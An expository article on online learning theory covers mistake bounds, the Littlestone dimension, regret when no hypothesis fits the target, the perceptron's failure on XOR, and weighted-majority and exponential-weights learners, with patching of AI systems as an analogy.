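# Why online learning promises low regret, not an end to mistakes, when no hypothesis fits the target

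## Online learning, mistake bounds and the assumption that some hypothesis is right

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies programs which answer one question at a time and find out after each answer whether it was right. There is no separate training period, and success is usually measured by the total number of mistakes. The best-known results limit that total however long the questions continue, but they assume that at least one of the rules under consideration always gives the correct answer. If one does, and the set of rules is not too rich, a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes. When no rule is always correct, the general guarantees only limit how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule in the set, and that rule may keep making mistakes forever.

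The standard model comes from Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, a paper mainly about picking out a few relevant features among many useless ones. (Barzdin and Freivald had discussed essentially the same model in 1972, as Littlestone noted.)

### The protocol, and what a patch corresponds to

Learning proceeds in rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. An input arrives.
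2. The learner predicts its label, 0 or 1.
3. The learner finds out the correct label and may change its rule for the future.

*Online Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Shalev-Shwartz (2011), illustrates this with someone who buys papayas. The buyer sees a papaya's shape and color, guesses whether it will be tasty, then bites into it to find out. The model allows any papayas to turn up in any order. Theorists imagine an adversary who picks the inputs to cause as many mistakes as possible. A bound that holds against the adversary also holds for random inputs, repetitive ones, and spam whose senders adapt to the filter.

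Without any restriction, the learner could not use the past to predict the future. The restriction comes from a *hypothesis class*, a set of input-output rules. Theorists compare the learner with these rules, and the learner often chooses from them. The *target* is the rule that gives the correct label for each input. The setting is *realizable* if some hypothesis in the class agrees with the target on every input that occurs. If the papaya buyer's class consists of rules such as "tasty when softer than a given level", the setting is realizable when some level of softness sorts every papaya correctly.

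Patching an AI system fits the same scheme. A user reports a bad output, and the developer works out what the system should have done and updates it. The report and the update together are a correction. The intended behavior is the target, and the hypothesis class contains every version of the system that the developer's updates could produce. The scheme simplifies a good deal, for example by assuming that somebody notices every mistake, but it lets us ask mathematically whether the patching will ever stop.

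### Halving

The obvious learner keeps any hypothesis that fits all the corrections so far and switches to another when that one fails. The hypotheses that still fit form the *version space*. Each mistake removes at least one of them, so with N hypotheses this learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes, and it can make that many. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 inputs has the label 1, and each of 1,000 hypotheses names a different input as that one. If the learner picks the hypothesis that names input 17, the adversary presents input 17 and reveals the label 0. That mistake eliminates only one hypothesis, and the adversary can do the same 998 more times.

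The *halving algorithm* does much better by letting the whole version space vote. It works for any finite class:

- Start with all N hypotheses on the list.
- When an input arrives, predict whatever label the majority of the list predicts.
- When the correct label comes, strike off every hypothesis that got it wrong.

If the algorithm errs, the majority was wrong, so at least half of the list goes. Take a class of 1,000 hypotheses. After one mistake at most 500 remain, and after further ones at most 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1. That is nine mistakes. A tenth would leave nobody on the list. In general, if V is the version space after M mistakes, then

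$$1 \le |V| \le N/2^{M},$$

which gives M ≤ log₂ N. For N = 1,000 the logarithm is about 9.97, and since mistakes come in whole numbers the bound is 9.

The right-hand inequality follows from counting and holds whatever the labels are. The left-hand inequality depends on realizability. Some hypothesis agrees with the target on every input, so no correction removes it, and the list cannot shrink below one. Without this assumption, a tenth mistake is possible. It would empty the list, and the proof gives no limit on the number of mistakes after that.

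### The Littlestone dimension

The size of the class is only a rough guide to how many mistakes are needed to learn it. In the example with one special input among 1,000, halving predicts 0 on almost every input, because only one hypothesis predicts 1 on each. The first mistake identifies the right hypothesis, so halving makes at most one mistake, although the log₂ N bound allows nine.

The exact figure depends on how long an adversary can keep contradicting the learner without contradicting every hypothesis. Consider four threshold rules on three inputs:

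| Hypothesis | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The adversary starts with input 2 and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. If the correct label is then 0, h₁ and h₂ still fit, and the adversary presents input 1, on which they disagree. If it is 1, h₃ and h₄ still fit, and the adversary presents input 3. The adversary again declares the prediction wrong. Either way, the learner has made two mistakes and one hypothesis still fits both labels.

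The adversary's plan is a binary tree of depth 2. Input 2 is at the root, inputs 1 and 3 are below it, and each branch represents one sequence of labels. The class *shatters* the tree, meaning that for every branch some hypothesis produces the labels along it. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree that the class shatters. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than that, because the adversary can walk down the tree and contradict each prediction, and shattering ensures that the labels stay realizable. Four hypotheses cannot shatter a tree of depth 3, which has eight branches, so the dimension here is exactly 2.

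For 1,000 thresholds in a row, the dimension is 9, so halving is already optimal for that class. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, calculated the exact dimension for rules that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it. There are about half a million such rules on 1,000 points, and the formula gives a dimension of 18. They also found that the natural strategy of waiting for a positive example, then running a binary search for each endpoint, is not quite optimal. On seven points, an adversary can force this strategy to make five mistakes, while an optimal strategy makes at most four.

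### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

The worst-case number of mistakes made by Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* equals the Littlestone dimension exactly. Like halving, the algorithm keeps a version space and splits it, for each input, into the hypotheses that predict 0 and those that predict 1. It then predicts the label of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension, whereas halving chooses the part with more hypotheses.

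Littlestone gave a class of nine functions on eight inputs for which the Halving algorithm can make more mistakes than the Standard Optimal Algorithm. On one of the inputs, five functions output 0 and four output 1. Finding the target among the five takes at most one further mistake, but finding it among the four can take two. Halving predicts 0, as the majority does. If that is wrong, the target is among the four, and Halving can make two more mistakes, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts 1 and never makes more than two mistakes in total.

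Each mistake lowers the dimension of the version space. Suppose the version space and both of its parts had dimension d. Then each part would shatter a tree of depth d. Joining these two trees under a root containing the current input would give a tree of depth d + 1 that the version space shatters, which contradicts its having dimension d. So if the version space has dimension d, at least one part has a smaller dimension. The algorithm predicts the label that corresponds to the part with the larger dimension. If the prediction is wrong, it keeps only the other part, whose dimension is at most d − 1.

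After d mistakes the dimension is at most 0. The empty set has dimension −1 by convention, but realizability guarantees that the version space always contains a hypothesis that matches the target, so the dimension must be exactly 0. The remaining hypotheses then agree with each other on every input, and therefore with the target on every input still to come, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

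The Standard Optimal Algorithm is mostly a theoretical benchmark. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) cites earlier proofs that even approximating the Littlestone dimension, d, is computationally intractable. The paper studies a learner that doesn't know its hypothesis class and has only a fitting procedure, which takes labeled examples and returns some hypothesis that agrees with them. This is much like a developer who retrains a model after each round of reports. In the worst case, such a learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to 2^d, compared with d for the Standard Optimal Algorithm. There is also an upper bound exponential in d, so corrections eventually end in the realizable setting, though there may be very many of them.

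### Proper and improper learners

Halving can predict with a rule outside the class. In the example with one special input among 1,000, it starts with the rule "0 on everything", which is not in the class. A *proper* learner must always predict with a member of the class, while an *improper* learner may use any rule. Halving and the Standard Optimal Algorithm are both improper in general.

The restriction to proper learners matters when the learner must commit to a complete rule before it sees the next input, as in Chase and Mehalel's (2026) *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*. Suppose that one of infinitely many inputs is special and has the label 1. In each round, a deterministic proper learner must name some input as the special one, and the adversary then presents that input with the label 0. The learner errs in every round, however many are played, even though the setting is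 realizable and the Littlestone dimension is 1.

Choosing hypotheses at random greatly reduces a proper learner's mistakes, provided that the adversary cannot foresee the choices. For a finite class of N hypotheses, Shalev-Shwartz proves that a learner who picks at random from the version space in each round makes at most ln N mistakes on average, or about 6.9 for 1,000 hypotheses. For infinite classes, Chase and Mehalel prove a bound proportional to the Littlestone dimension times log T, where T is the number of rounds, and show that for some classes this bound cannot be improved. For those classes, no fixed limit holds on a proper learner's mistakes, even when the class contains a perfect hypothesis. They note that the class may represent a prescribed family of models, outside which a rule cannot be meaningfully implemented. A developer who can ship only one family of models faces this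 restriction.

### What termination means

*Termination* means that the learner makes only finitely many mistakes on an infinite sequence of inputs, so corrections eventually stop. A mistake bound implies termination but does not limit when the last mistake occurs. As Littlestone pointed out, the adversary can repeat one easy input a million times before showing anything new, so a learner with a bound of nine mistakes may make its ninth after years without an error.

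The learner also usually cannot tell whether it has made its last mistake. A learner with a bound of nine that has erred four times may make no more mistakes, or as many as five. If the same papaya turned up every day, the buyer would soon stop erring but would still have a large version space, with no idea which hypothesis was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has found the right answer. A learner can conclude that it is done if it has used up its whole bound or its version space has shrunk to a single hypothesis, but that conclusion depends on the assumption of realizability.

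A different kind of feedback would certify that the learner's rule is correct. In Dana Angluin's model of *equivalence queries*, the learner submits its entire rule to a teacher, who either confirms that it matches the target or returns an input on which it fails. Littlestone showed how to convert any learner with a mistake bound into one that uses these queries and needs at most one more query than the bound. The extra query is the one in which the teacher confirms the rule, which users who report failures one by one never do.

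A learner can also be certain to stop making mistakes eventually even when no limit on their number can be set in advance. Suppose the correct rule labels whole numbers 1 from some cut-off upward and 0 below it. The learner can predict 0 until it sees its first positive example, say 5,000, and then predict 1 for every number at least as large as the smallest positive example so far. Each later mistake lowers that smallest example, which can happen only finitely many times. The number of mistakes still has no limit known in advance, because the first positive example could be arbitrarily large.

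*A Theory of Universal Learning (2020)* shows that if a class shatters no tree of infinite depth, some learner makes finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence. If the class does shatter one, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. The proof of the first result uses realizability as before, because an endless run of mistakes would, after finitely many of them, leave no hypothesis consistent with the labels, which realizability rules out. Thresholds on the real line shatter such a tree, since another cut-off always fits between any two. Realizability therefore does not guarantee that mistakes end, even for a class this simple.

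The adversary in that game can keep changing the target as long as the target fits its past answers. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) instead requires the adversary to fix the target at the start, and lets the number of mistakes depend on the target. A learner can then guarantee finitely many mistakes exactly when the class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. The class of all computable yes-or-no rules meets this condition because there are only countably many programs.

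### Regret, when no hypothesis is right

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, call realizability a rather strong assumption, and Lu uses nearly the same words. In the *non-realizable* or *agnostic* setting, nobody assumes that any hypothesis agrees with the target, and no finite bound on mistakes holds in general. What theorists bound instead is a difference. The *best-in-class error* is the number of mistakes that the best single hypothesis makes on the same sequence, judged in hindsight. The *regret* is the learner's mistakes minus that number. Over T rounds, with ŷ for the prediction and y for the correct label,

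$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} 1[\hat{y}_t \neq y_t] \; - \; \min_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} 1[h(x_t) \neq y_t].$$

The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round shrinks toward zero. A learner can meet this goal and still keep making mistakes. Suppose the best hypothesis errs once in every 100 rounds and the learner's regret is √T. After 10,000 rounds the learner has made 200 mistakes, 100 more than the best hypothesis. After a million rounds it has made 11,000, and after 100 million rounds 1,010,000. Its error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.01%, approaching the best hypothesis's 1% rather than zero.

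A learner can have low regret and still make many mistakes. If the labels are coin tosses, every hypothesis in a small class will be wrong about half the time, so a learner that is also wrong half the time has low regret. Shalev-Shwartz's notes say that low regret means few mistakes only if the class contains a hypothesis that more or less explains the data.

The regret guarantee is an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that the learner will err forever. An improper learner may even make fewer mistakes than every hypothesis in the class. Mistakes can also be guaranteed to end when the best hypothesis has a few exceptions. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2022) studies sequences on which the best hypothesis errs at most k times in total, where k = 0 is the realizable case. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension,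 the learner's mistakes on these sequences have a finite bound that grows with k. This guarantee no longer holds when every hypothesis in the class errs infinitely often.

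## Two small learners whose corrections never end

A learner with 16 inputs and 17 hypotheses can keep making mistakes forever. The hypotheses are thresholds, and the target is an interval that no threshold matches. The perceptron, one of the oldest learning rules, can also keep making mistakes forever with only four inputs. In both examples, the target never changes and every correction is accurate.

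### Thresholds against an interval

The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 16. The hypothesis with threshold k outputs 1 for every number from k upward and 0 below it. The threshold k runs from 1 to 17, and the hypothesis with k = 17 always outputs 0. The target is 1 from 5 to 12 and 0 elsewhere, so no hypothesis matches it. The papaya buyer would be in the same position if hard and mushy papayas both tasted bad, but the buyer only considered rules of the form "tasty when softer than a given level".

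Suppose halving receives 12 as its first input. Twelve of the 17 thresholds predict 1, so halving correctly predicts 1 and removes thresholds 13 to 17. The next input is 13. The twelve remaining thresholds all predict 1, but the correct label is 0, so halving removes them all and the version space is empty. No threshold could have survived both inputs, because labeling 12 as 1 requires a k of at most 12 and labeling 13 as 0 requires a k of at least 14.

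Halving had made only one mistake at that point, although the log₂ N bound for 17 hypotheses would allow four. Here the version space was unanimous and wrong, which can't happen in the realizable setting because one of its members always matches the target.

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) point out in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that halving has nothing left to base a prediction on once the version space is empty. The algorithm contains no instruction for this case, so a programmer has to add one. Restoring the full list and starting again can work badly. If the inputs alternate between 13 and 12, the full list votes 1 on 13, which is wrong. Only thresholds 14 to 17 remain, and they vote 0 on 12, which is also wrong. This empties the list, the programmer's instruction restores it, and the same two mistakes follow. This learner errs in every round, while any fixed threshold up to 12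 errs in half of them.

An empty version space at least shows that something is wrong. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a program that learns which articles a user reads. After five articles, two hypotheses remain: the user reads everything about crime, or only crime stories that are not local. If the user then reads an article about music with no crime in it, both hypotheses fail. The chapter concludes that the target is outside the class, but warns that a single mislabeled example can also empty the version space. A developer with two irreconcilable bug reports would therefore want to check both before concluding that the class is wrong. In the threshold example, checking would confirm both labels.

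### Repairs that bring back the other failure

No threshold is right everywhere, but some are much better than others:

| Threshold k | Inputs it gets wrong | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 and 13–16 | 8 |
| 5 | 13–16 | 4 |
| 12 | 5–11 and 13–16 | 11 |
| 13 | 5–16 | 12 |
| 14 | 5–12 and 14–16 | 11 |
| 17 | 5–12 | 8 |

The best is k = 5, which is wrong on 4 of the 16 inputs. If all inputs occur equally often, the best-in-class error is one mistake in four rounds.

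Now suppose that the learner must deploy one threshold before each input arrives, much as a developer releases a version of a program before anyone uses it. (A learner that saw the input first could use k = 5 for 12 and k = 14 for 13, and get both right.) A tester who can see the deployed threshold always has a failure to show. If k is at most 12, the tester enters 13, and otherwise 12. Say the learner starts with the best threshold and, after each failure, moves to the nearest threshold that gets the failed input right:

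| Round | Deployed k | Tester's input | Answer | Correct label | New k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

From round 2 on, the learner's threshold alternates between 14 and 12. Each update corrects the error on the reported input and brings back the error on the other. A learner that stores only its current threshold and the latest report never detects that the reports conflict, but one that stored both reports would detect the conflict after the second.

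The repairs also do damage that doesn't show up in the tester's reports. The original threshold, k = 5, was wrong on four inputs, but 14 and 12 are each wrong on 11. For users who enter all 16 numbers equally often, the first repair raises the error rate from 25% to about 69%. A different repair would not help much, because every threshold that is right on 13 is wrong on all eight numbers from 5 to 12. These users would have been far better off if k = 5 had stayed in place, but the tester would still have reported one failure per round.

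Regret is also high. After *T* rounds, the learner has made *T* mistakes. If the tester entered 13 in *a* of those rounds, a threshold of 5 would have erred *a* times and a threshold of 14 would have erred *T* − *a* times. At least one of those numbers is at most *T*/2, so the regret is at least *T*/2, however the learner chooses its next threshold.

Ben-David and colleagues credit Thomas Cover with a related observation from 1965: if the labels may depend on the learner's prediction, no learner can guarantee vanishing regret per round, even against a class of two functions. In the threshold example, the labels depend only on the input, but the tester gains the same power by choosing the input after seeing the threshold. Theorists usually prevent this by requiring the environment to commit to its choice before the learner makes a randomized prediction. The learner could also defeat this tester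 by storing the exceptions or by widening the class to include intervals.

### A perceptron on XOR

The tester adapts to the learner, but a learner can do just as badly on a sequence that nobody adapts to it. Frank Rosenblatt's *perceptron* multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the *bias*, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. With two inputs, each hypothesis amounts to a line in the plane, with the answer +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake. If x is the input, with an extra coordinate fixed at 1 for the bias, and y is the correct label, the correction is

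$$w \leftarrow w + y\,x.$$

Take two inputs that are each 1 or −1, and let the target be XOR ("exclusive or"), which is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they are equal. Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorem that no perceptron computes this function appears in *Perceptrons*, a chapter on the University of Notre Dame's website. Start with all weights at zero and count a sum of zero as a mistake. One pass through the four inputs then goes as follows, with the bias as the third weight:

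| Input | Label | Weights before | Sum | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | +1 | (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | (0, −2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | (0, −2, 0) | −2 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

The perceptron misclassifies all four inputs and ends the pass with the weights it started with, so every later pass is identical.

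Multiplying each sum by the correct label gives a score that is positive when the answer is right. A correction on one input raises its score by 3 and lowers each of the others by 1. When their turns come, the inputs therefore have scores of 0, −1, −2 and −3, and after four corrections the changes cancel. The same arithmetic proves that no line computes XOR, because the four scores add up to zero for any weights and so cannot all be positive.

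This result doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, as long as each appears once per pass. It hardly depends on how ties are treated either. Counting a sum of zero as +1 leaves the trace unchanged, while counting it as −1 means the perceptron gets its first answer right and every later one wrong.

The line with weights (1, 1, 1) is a much better hypothesis. It is wrong only on (1, 1), so it errs once in every four rounds. After T rounds the perceptron has made T mistakes and the line has made T/4, so the perceptron's regret is 3T/4. Even a rule that always answered +1 would be wrong only half the time.

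Drawing the inputs at random helps the perceptron only slightly. The perceptron then errs exactly when an input turns up for the first time since the weights were last zero. The weights return to zero after the fourth mistake, when all four inputs have turned up, which takes 8⅓ rounds on average. Four mistakes per 8⅓ rounds is an error rate of 48%, compared with 25% for the best line.

### The perceptron's mistake bound

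The perceptron does have a guarantee when some line is right about everything. Freund and Schapire (1998), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, repeat the classic proof, which goes back to Block and Novikoff. Let R be the length of the longest input vector. Suppose that some weight vector u of length 1 gives y(u·x) ≥ γ on every example, for some positive number γ. This number is the *margin*, the distance by which every example clears the dividing line. Then the number of mistakes M satisfies

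$$M \le (R/\gamma)^2.$$

The proof compares two effects of the corrections:

- Each correction raises w·u by at least γ, so after M mistakes w·u is at least Mγ.
- Each correction raises the squared length of w by at most R². This is because the perceptron corrects only when y(w·x) is zero or negative, so the added vector never points in the same general direction as w. After M mistakes, the length of w is at most √M·R.

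Since u has length 1, w·u cannot exceed the length of w. So Mγ ≤ √M·R, which gives the bound. The number of inputs per example doesn't appear in it.

Changing one label in the XOR example makes the theorem apply. If (1, 1) has the label +1, the target becomes OR, which is −1 only when both inputs are −1. The weights (1, 1, 1), scaled to length 1, then separate the data with γ = 1/√3. R is √3 when the bias coordinate is included, so the perceptron makes at most nine mistakes on any sequence. It makes only one mistake in the order used above. With the original label of −1, the second step of the proof still holds but the first fails, because no u has a positive margin.

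Even with separable data, a tiny margin can make the corrections go on for a very long time. Sundgot and Gulliksen, in *The Perceptron Algorithm*, construct separable data on which the number of corrections grows faster than exponentially with the number of inputs. For 31 inputs of ±1 plus a bias, their lower bound is 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion corrections, regardless of the order in which the perceptron corrects its mistakes. In practice, an observer could not tell from the number of corrections whether they would ever end.

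### Slack for examples on the wrong side

Freund and Schapire also prove a version for data that no line separates. Choose any u of length 1 and any positive γ, and let each example's shortfall be the amount by which it misses the margin:

$$d_i = \max\{0,\; \gamma - y_i(u\cdot x_i)\}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}.$$

The perceptron then makes at most ((R + D)/γ)² mistakes. The proof gives each example its own extra coordinate and extends u with weights on those coordinates to make up the shortfall. The enlarged data are separable, so the original theorem applies. The perceptron's predictions stay the same, because an example's extra coordinate has no effect until after the prediction on that example.

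This bound is useful when the shortfalls are few or small, but on XOR they keep accumulating. With the OR line again, three of the four inputs have no shortfall, but (1, 1) has one of 4/√3 each time it appears. Over T rounds, for T a multiple of four, the bound is 4T + 12√T + 9. After 100 rounds it is 529, although the perceptron can make at most 100 mistakes. No other choice of u and γ could bring the bound below T, because the perceptron makes T mistakes.

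The perceptron also has a guarantee when the number of exceptions is limited. Filmus and colleagues derive a mistake bound for the case where all but k examples are separable with a margin. For the OR line, the bound is 9 + 8k. If the example (1, 1) → −1 appeared only ten times among examples that fit OR, the perceptron would make at most 89 mistakes, however long the sequence.

### Bounded weights and endless corrections

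Even when no line separates the examples and the corrections never end, the perceptron's weights stay bounded. Block and Levin (1970) proved this for any finite set of examples, separable or not, in *On the boundedness of an iterative procedure for solving a system*. The result is called the *perceptron cycling theorem*. Gelfand, Chen and colleagues, in *On Herding and the Perceptron Cycling Theorem*, explain that Minsky and Papert had published it first, with a gap in the proof that Block and Levin closed. Block and Levin's proof showed that a bound exists but not how large it is, and Sundgot and Gulliksen later gave a formula for one.

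The perceptron's weights can stay bounded without ever converging. If no line separates the examples, any choice of weights misclassifies at least one of them, so repeated passes keep producing corrections. When the inputs are whole numbers and the weights start at zero, the bound leaves only finitely many possible weight vectors. If the examples also come in a fixed order, the perceptron must eventually return to the same weights at the same point in a pass, and from then on it repeats the same cycle of corrections. On XOR this happens after four corrections, and the weight vector is never longer than 2.

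Gelfand and colleagues draw a more encouraging conclusion from the theorem. The sum of all corrections is the difference between the current and initial weights. If that sum stays bounded, the average correction over T updates shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the perceptron's predictions correlate with the inputs, on average, in the same way as the correct labels do. This guarantee is about averages, and accuracy can still be very poor. XOR labels have zero correlation with either input, and so do their opposites. The perceptron in the trace gives the opposite of the correct label every time, yet its correlations match those of the correct labels exactly at the end of each pass.

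Combining the weight vectors from the cycle doesn't fix the perceptron's errors on XOR either. Freund and Schapire's *voted perceptron* keeps every weight vector and predicts by a vote among them, giving more votes to those that lasted longer between mistakes. In the trace, each vector lasts equally long, so all get equal votes. If the zero vector abstains, the vote is right on (1, 1) and (1, −1) and wrong on the other two points, which is no better than always answering +1.

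Correcting each mistake as it comes is a natural rule, but on XOR the corrections never end and the learner doesn't achieve low regret. The hypothesis class explains only part of this failure. Filmus and colleagues prove that when the best hypothesis errs k times, the optimal deterministic learner makes about 2k mistakes in the worst case, plus terms that grow more slowly than k. On XOR, k is a quarter of the rounds, so such a learner would err in no more than about half the rounds in the long run. A learner that randomizes its predictions could lower its expected error rate to about a quarter, which matches the best line.

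## Predicting with a thousand experts when none is perfect

The perceptron was wrong about XOR in every round, although the best line was wrong in only a quarter of them. Some other learners provably do almost as well as the best rule in their class on any sequence of inputs and labels. Theorists usually describe these learners in terms of *experts*, which can be anything that predicts a label in every round, such as a hypothesis, a person or another learning program. The learner sees all the experts' predictions before it makes its own.

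If the best of 1,000 experts is wrong in 2% of rounds, a good learner can keep its error rate close to 2% without knowing in advance which expert is best. To do so, it must be unpredictable and must never rule out an expert completely.

### Cover's argument

An adversary needs only two experts to force high regret on a predictable learner. One expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. After each prediction, the adversary declares the opposite label correct, so the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds. One of the two experts makes at most T/2 mistakes, so the regret is at least T/2, as it was against the tester in the threshold example. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) presents Cover's argument in this form.

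An adversary who knows a deterministic learner's program can simulate it and, before the first round, write down labels that will make every prediction wrong. Suppose the learner predicts whichever label has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie. It is wrong every time on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while an expert that always predicts the same label is right half the time.

Two changes together make low regret possible. The learner predicts at random, with probabilities it computes from past rounds, and the adversary must fix the label before the random draw. As Shalev-Shwartz notes, the adversary may still know the learner's strategy and the results of all earlier draws, but not the result of the current one.

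A learner that tosses a fair coin in every round then makes T/2 mistakes on average, whatever labels the adversary chooses. Suppose that only 30% of the labels are 1. The expert that always predicts 0 is wrong 30% of the time, while the coin-tossing learner is still wrong 50% of the time. Low regret requires the learner to make nearly as few mistakes as the better constant expert, without knowing in advance which one that is.

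*A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) explains a more general question from Cover's 1965 paper, which is what error rates a learner can achieve if we specify a rate separately for each possible sequence of n labels. Averaged over all 2ⁿ sequences, every learner is wrong exactly half the time, so a learner that does better on some sequences must do worse on others. A learner can achieve any specified rates that average one half, provided that changing a single label never changes the specified rate by more than 1/n.

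For the two constants, the natural target for the learner's error rate is the error rate of the better constant plus a small allowance. The allowance must be large enough to bring the target's average over all sequences up to one half. In n fair coin tosses, the rarer side comes up about n/2 − 0.4√n times on average, so a regret of about 0.4√n is both achievable and unavoidable. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 40 mistakes.

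Randomizing alone does not guarantee low regret. Sridharan's lecture slides describe a learner that predicts each label with a probability equal to its frequency so far. Suppose the first 10,000 labels are 0 and the next 20,000 are 1. The learner makes about 10,990 mistakes on average, nearly all in the second part, because it shifts too slowly toward 1. The expert that always predicts 1 makes 10,000. If both parts are ten times as long, the gap is ten times as large, so regret per round does not shrink.

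### When a deployed system meets the conditions

A weather forecaster meets Cover's conditions, because rain does not depend on the forecast. A program that answers questions also meets them if nobody can change the correct answers and the program makes a fresh, unpredictable draw for each question.

People may adapt to what they saw earlier. Littlestone and Warmuth allow the inputs and labels to depend in any way on the learner's previous predictions. Spammers who study which of yesterday's messages got through therefore do not invalidate the guarantee, as long as the filter draws again for every message. They do invalidate it if the developer draws one version of the filter at random and leaves it running for a month. After a few days of probing, they may know which version they face, and the draw no longer hides anything. (A single draw is enough when the inputs and labels take no notice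 of the predictions at all.)

In the threshold example, a learner that secretly tossed a coin each round to choose between thresholds 5 and 14 would have been wrong only half the time on average against the tester, because one threshold is right on 12 and the other on 13.

In some applications the correct answer depends on the answer given. If a navigation program predicts that a road will be clear, enough drivers may take it to cause a jam. Choosing the prediction at random doesn't help, because the drivers react to whichever prediction is chosen.

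Failure reports alone don't show a system's regret, because regret counts every round, including the correct answers that nobody reports. Users choose which rounds to report after the draw, so a developer who sees only the reported failures sees a system that is always wrong. The system could have very low regret over all its uses and still produce a steady stream of complaints.

### Deleting an expert or reducing its weight

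Halving deletes an expert after its first error. If the best expert errs at random in 2% of rounds, halving has an 87% chance of deleting it within the first 100 rounds, and the list eventually becomes empty, as it did with the thresholds.

Littlestone and Warmuth's *Weighted Majority* algorithm reduces the influence of an expert that errs. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the learner predicts the label whose supporters have more total weight. After each round, the learner multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a fixed number β, where 0 ≤ β < 1. With β = 0, this is the halving algorithm. With β = ½, an expert that has erred once has half the weight of one that hasn't erred, and their weights are equal again as soon as the other errs too.

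The proof of a mistake bound follows the total weight. Take β = ½. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong label. That part loses half its value, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If the learner has made M mistakes and the best expert has made m, then

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{m} \le \text{total weight} \le 1000\left(\tfrac34\right)^{M},$$

which gives M ≤ 2.41m + 24, with the numbers rounded.

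In the proof for halving, the left-hand side was 1, which relied on realizability. Here it is the weight of the best expert, which stays positive no matter how many mistakes that expert makes.

Weighted Majority reduces the weight of experts that err instead of discarding them, so its bound is worse when some expert is perfect, at 24 mistakes compared with 9 for halving. If the best expert errs 200 times, Weighted Majority still has a bound of 505, while halving has none.

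A weight can also fall so far that it takes a long time to recover. Suppose expert A is right in each of the first 1,000 rounds, while all the others are wrong in half of them. In the next 1,000 rounds, expert B is always right, while A and the rest are wrong half the time. B starts the second stretch with a weight of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so the learner keeps following A and makes roughly 500 mistakes. Its regret is still close to zero, because regret compares the learner with the best *single* expert over all 2,000 rounds, and A and B have also made 500 mistakes each.

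Littlestone and Warmuth have a variant for such cases that stops reducing an expert's weight once it has fallen to a set fraction of the average weight. With β = ½ and a floor at a quarter of the average, their formula gives at most 67 mistakes in each stretch during which some expert is perfect, and so at most 134 in total in the example.

### Exponential weights

Weighted Majority is deterministic, so Cover's argument applies to it. The randomized version, often called *exponential weights*, works as follows:

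- Give every expert a weight of 1.
- In each round, predict 1 with a probability equal to the share of the total weight that belongs to experts predicting 1.
- When the label arrives, multiply the weight of every wrong expert by e^(−η), where η is a positive number called the *learning rate*.

The second step is equivalent to picking an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copying its prediction. Where fractional predictions make sense, as in weather forecasting, the learner can announce the probability itself instead of drawing an expert. The same bound then limits the total distance between its forecasts and the outcomes.

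To derive the bound, let p_t be the share of the weight that belongs to wrong experts in round t. This is also the learner's probability of making a mistake. If W_t is the total weight before the round, then

$$W_{t+1} = W_t\,(1 - p_t + p_t e^{-\eta}) \le W_t\, e^{-\eta p_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality on the right is a standard one known as Hoeffding's lemma. The total weight starts at N, the number of experts, so after T rounds it is at most

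$$N \exp\Big(-\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t + \eta^2 T/8\Big).$$

It is also at least e^(−ηM*), the weight of the best expert after M* mistakes. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t - M^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected regret. On the right, a small η makes the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to stop listening to bad experts. A large η makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single errors. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the two terms equal and yields

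$$\text{expected regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, T \ln N}.$$

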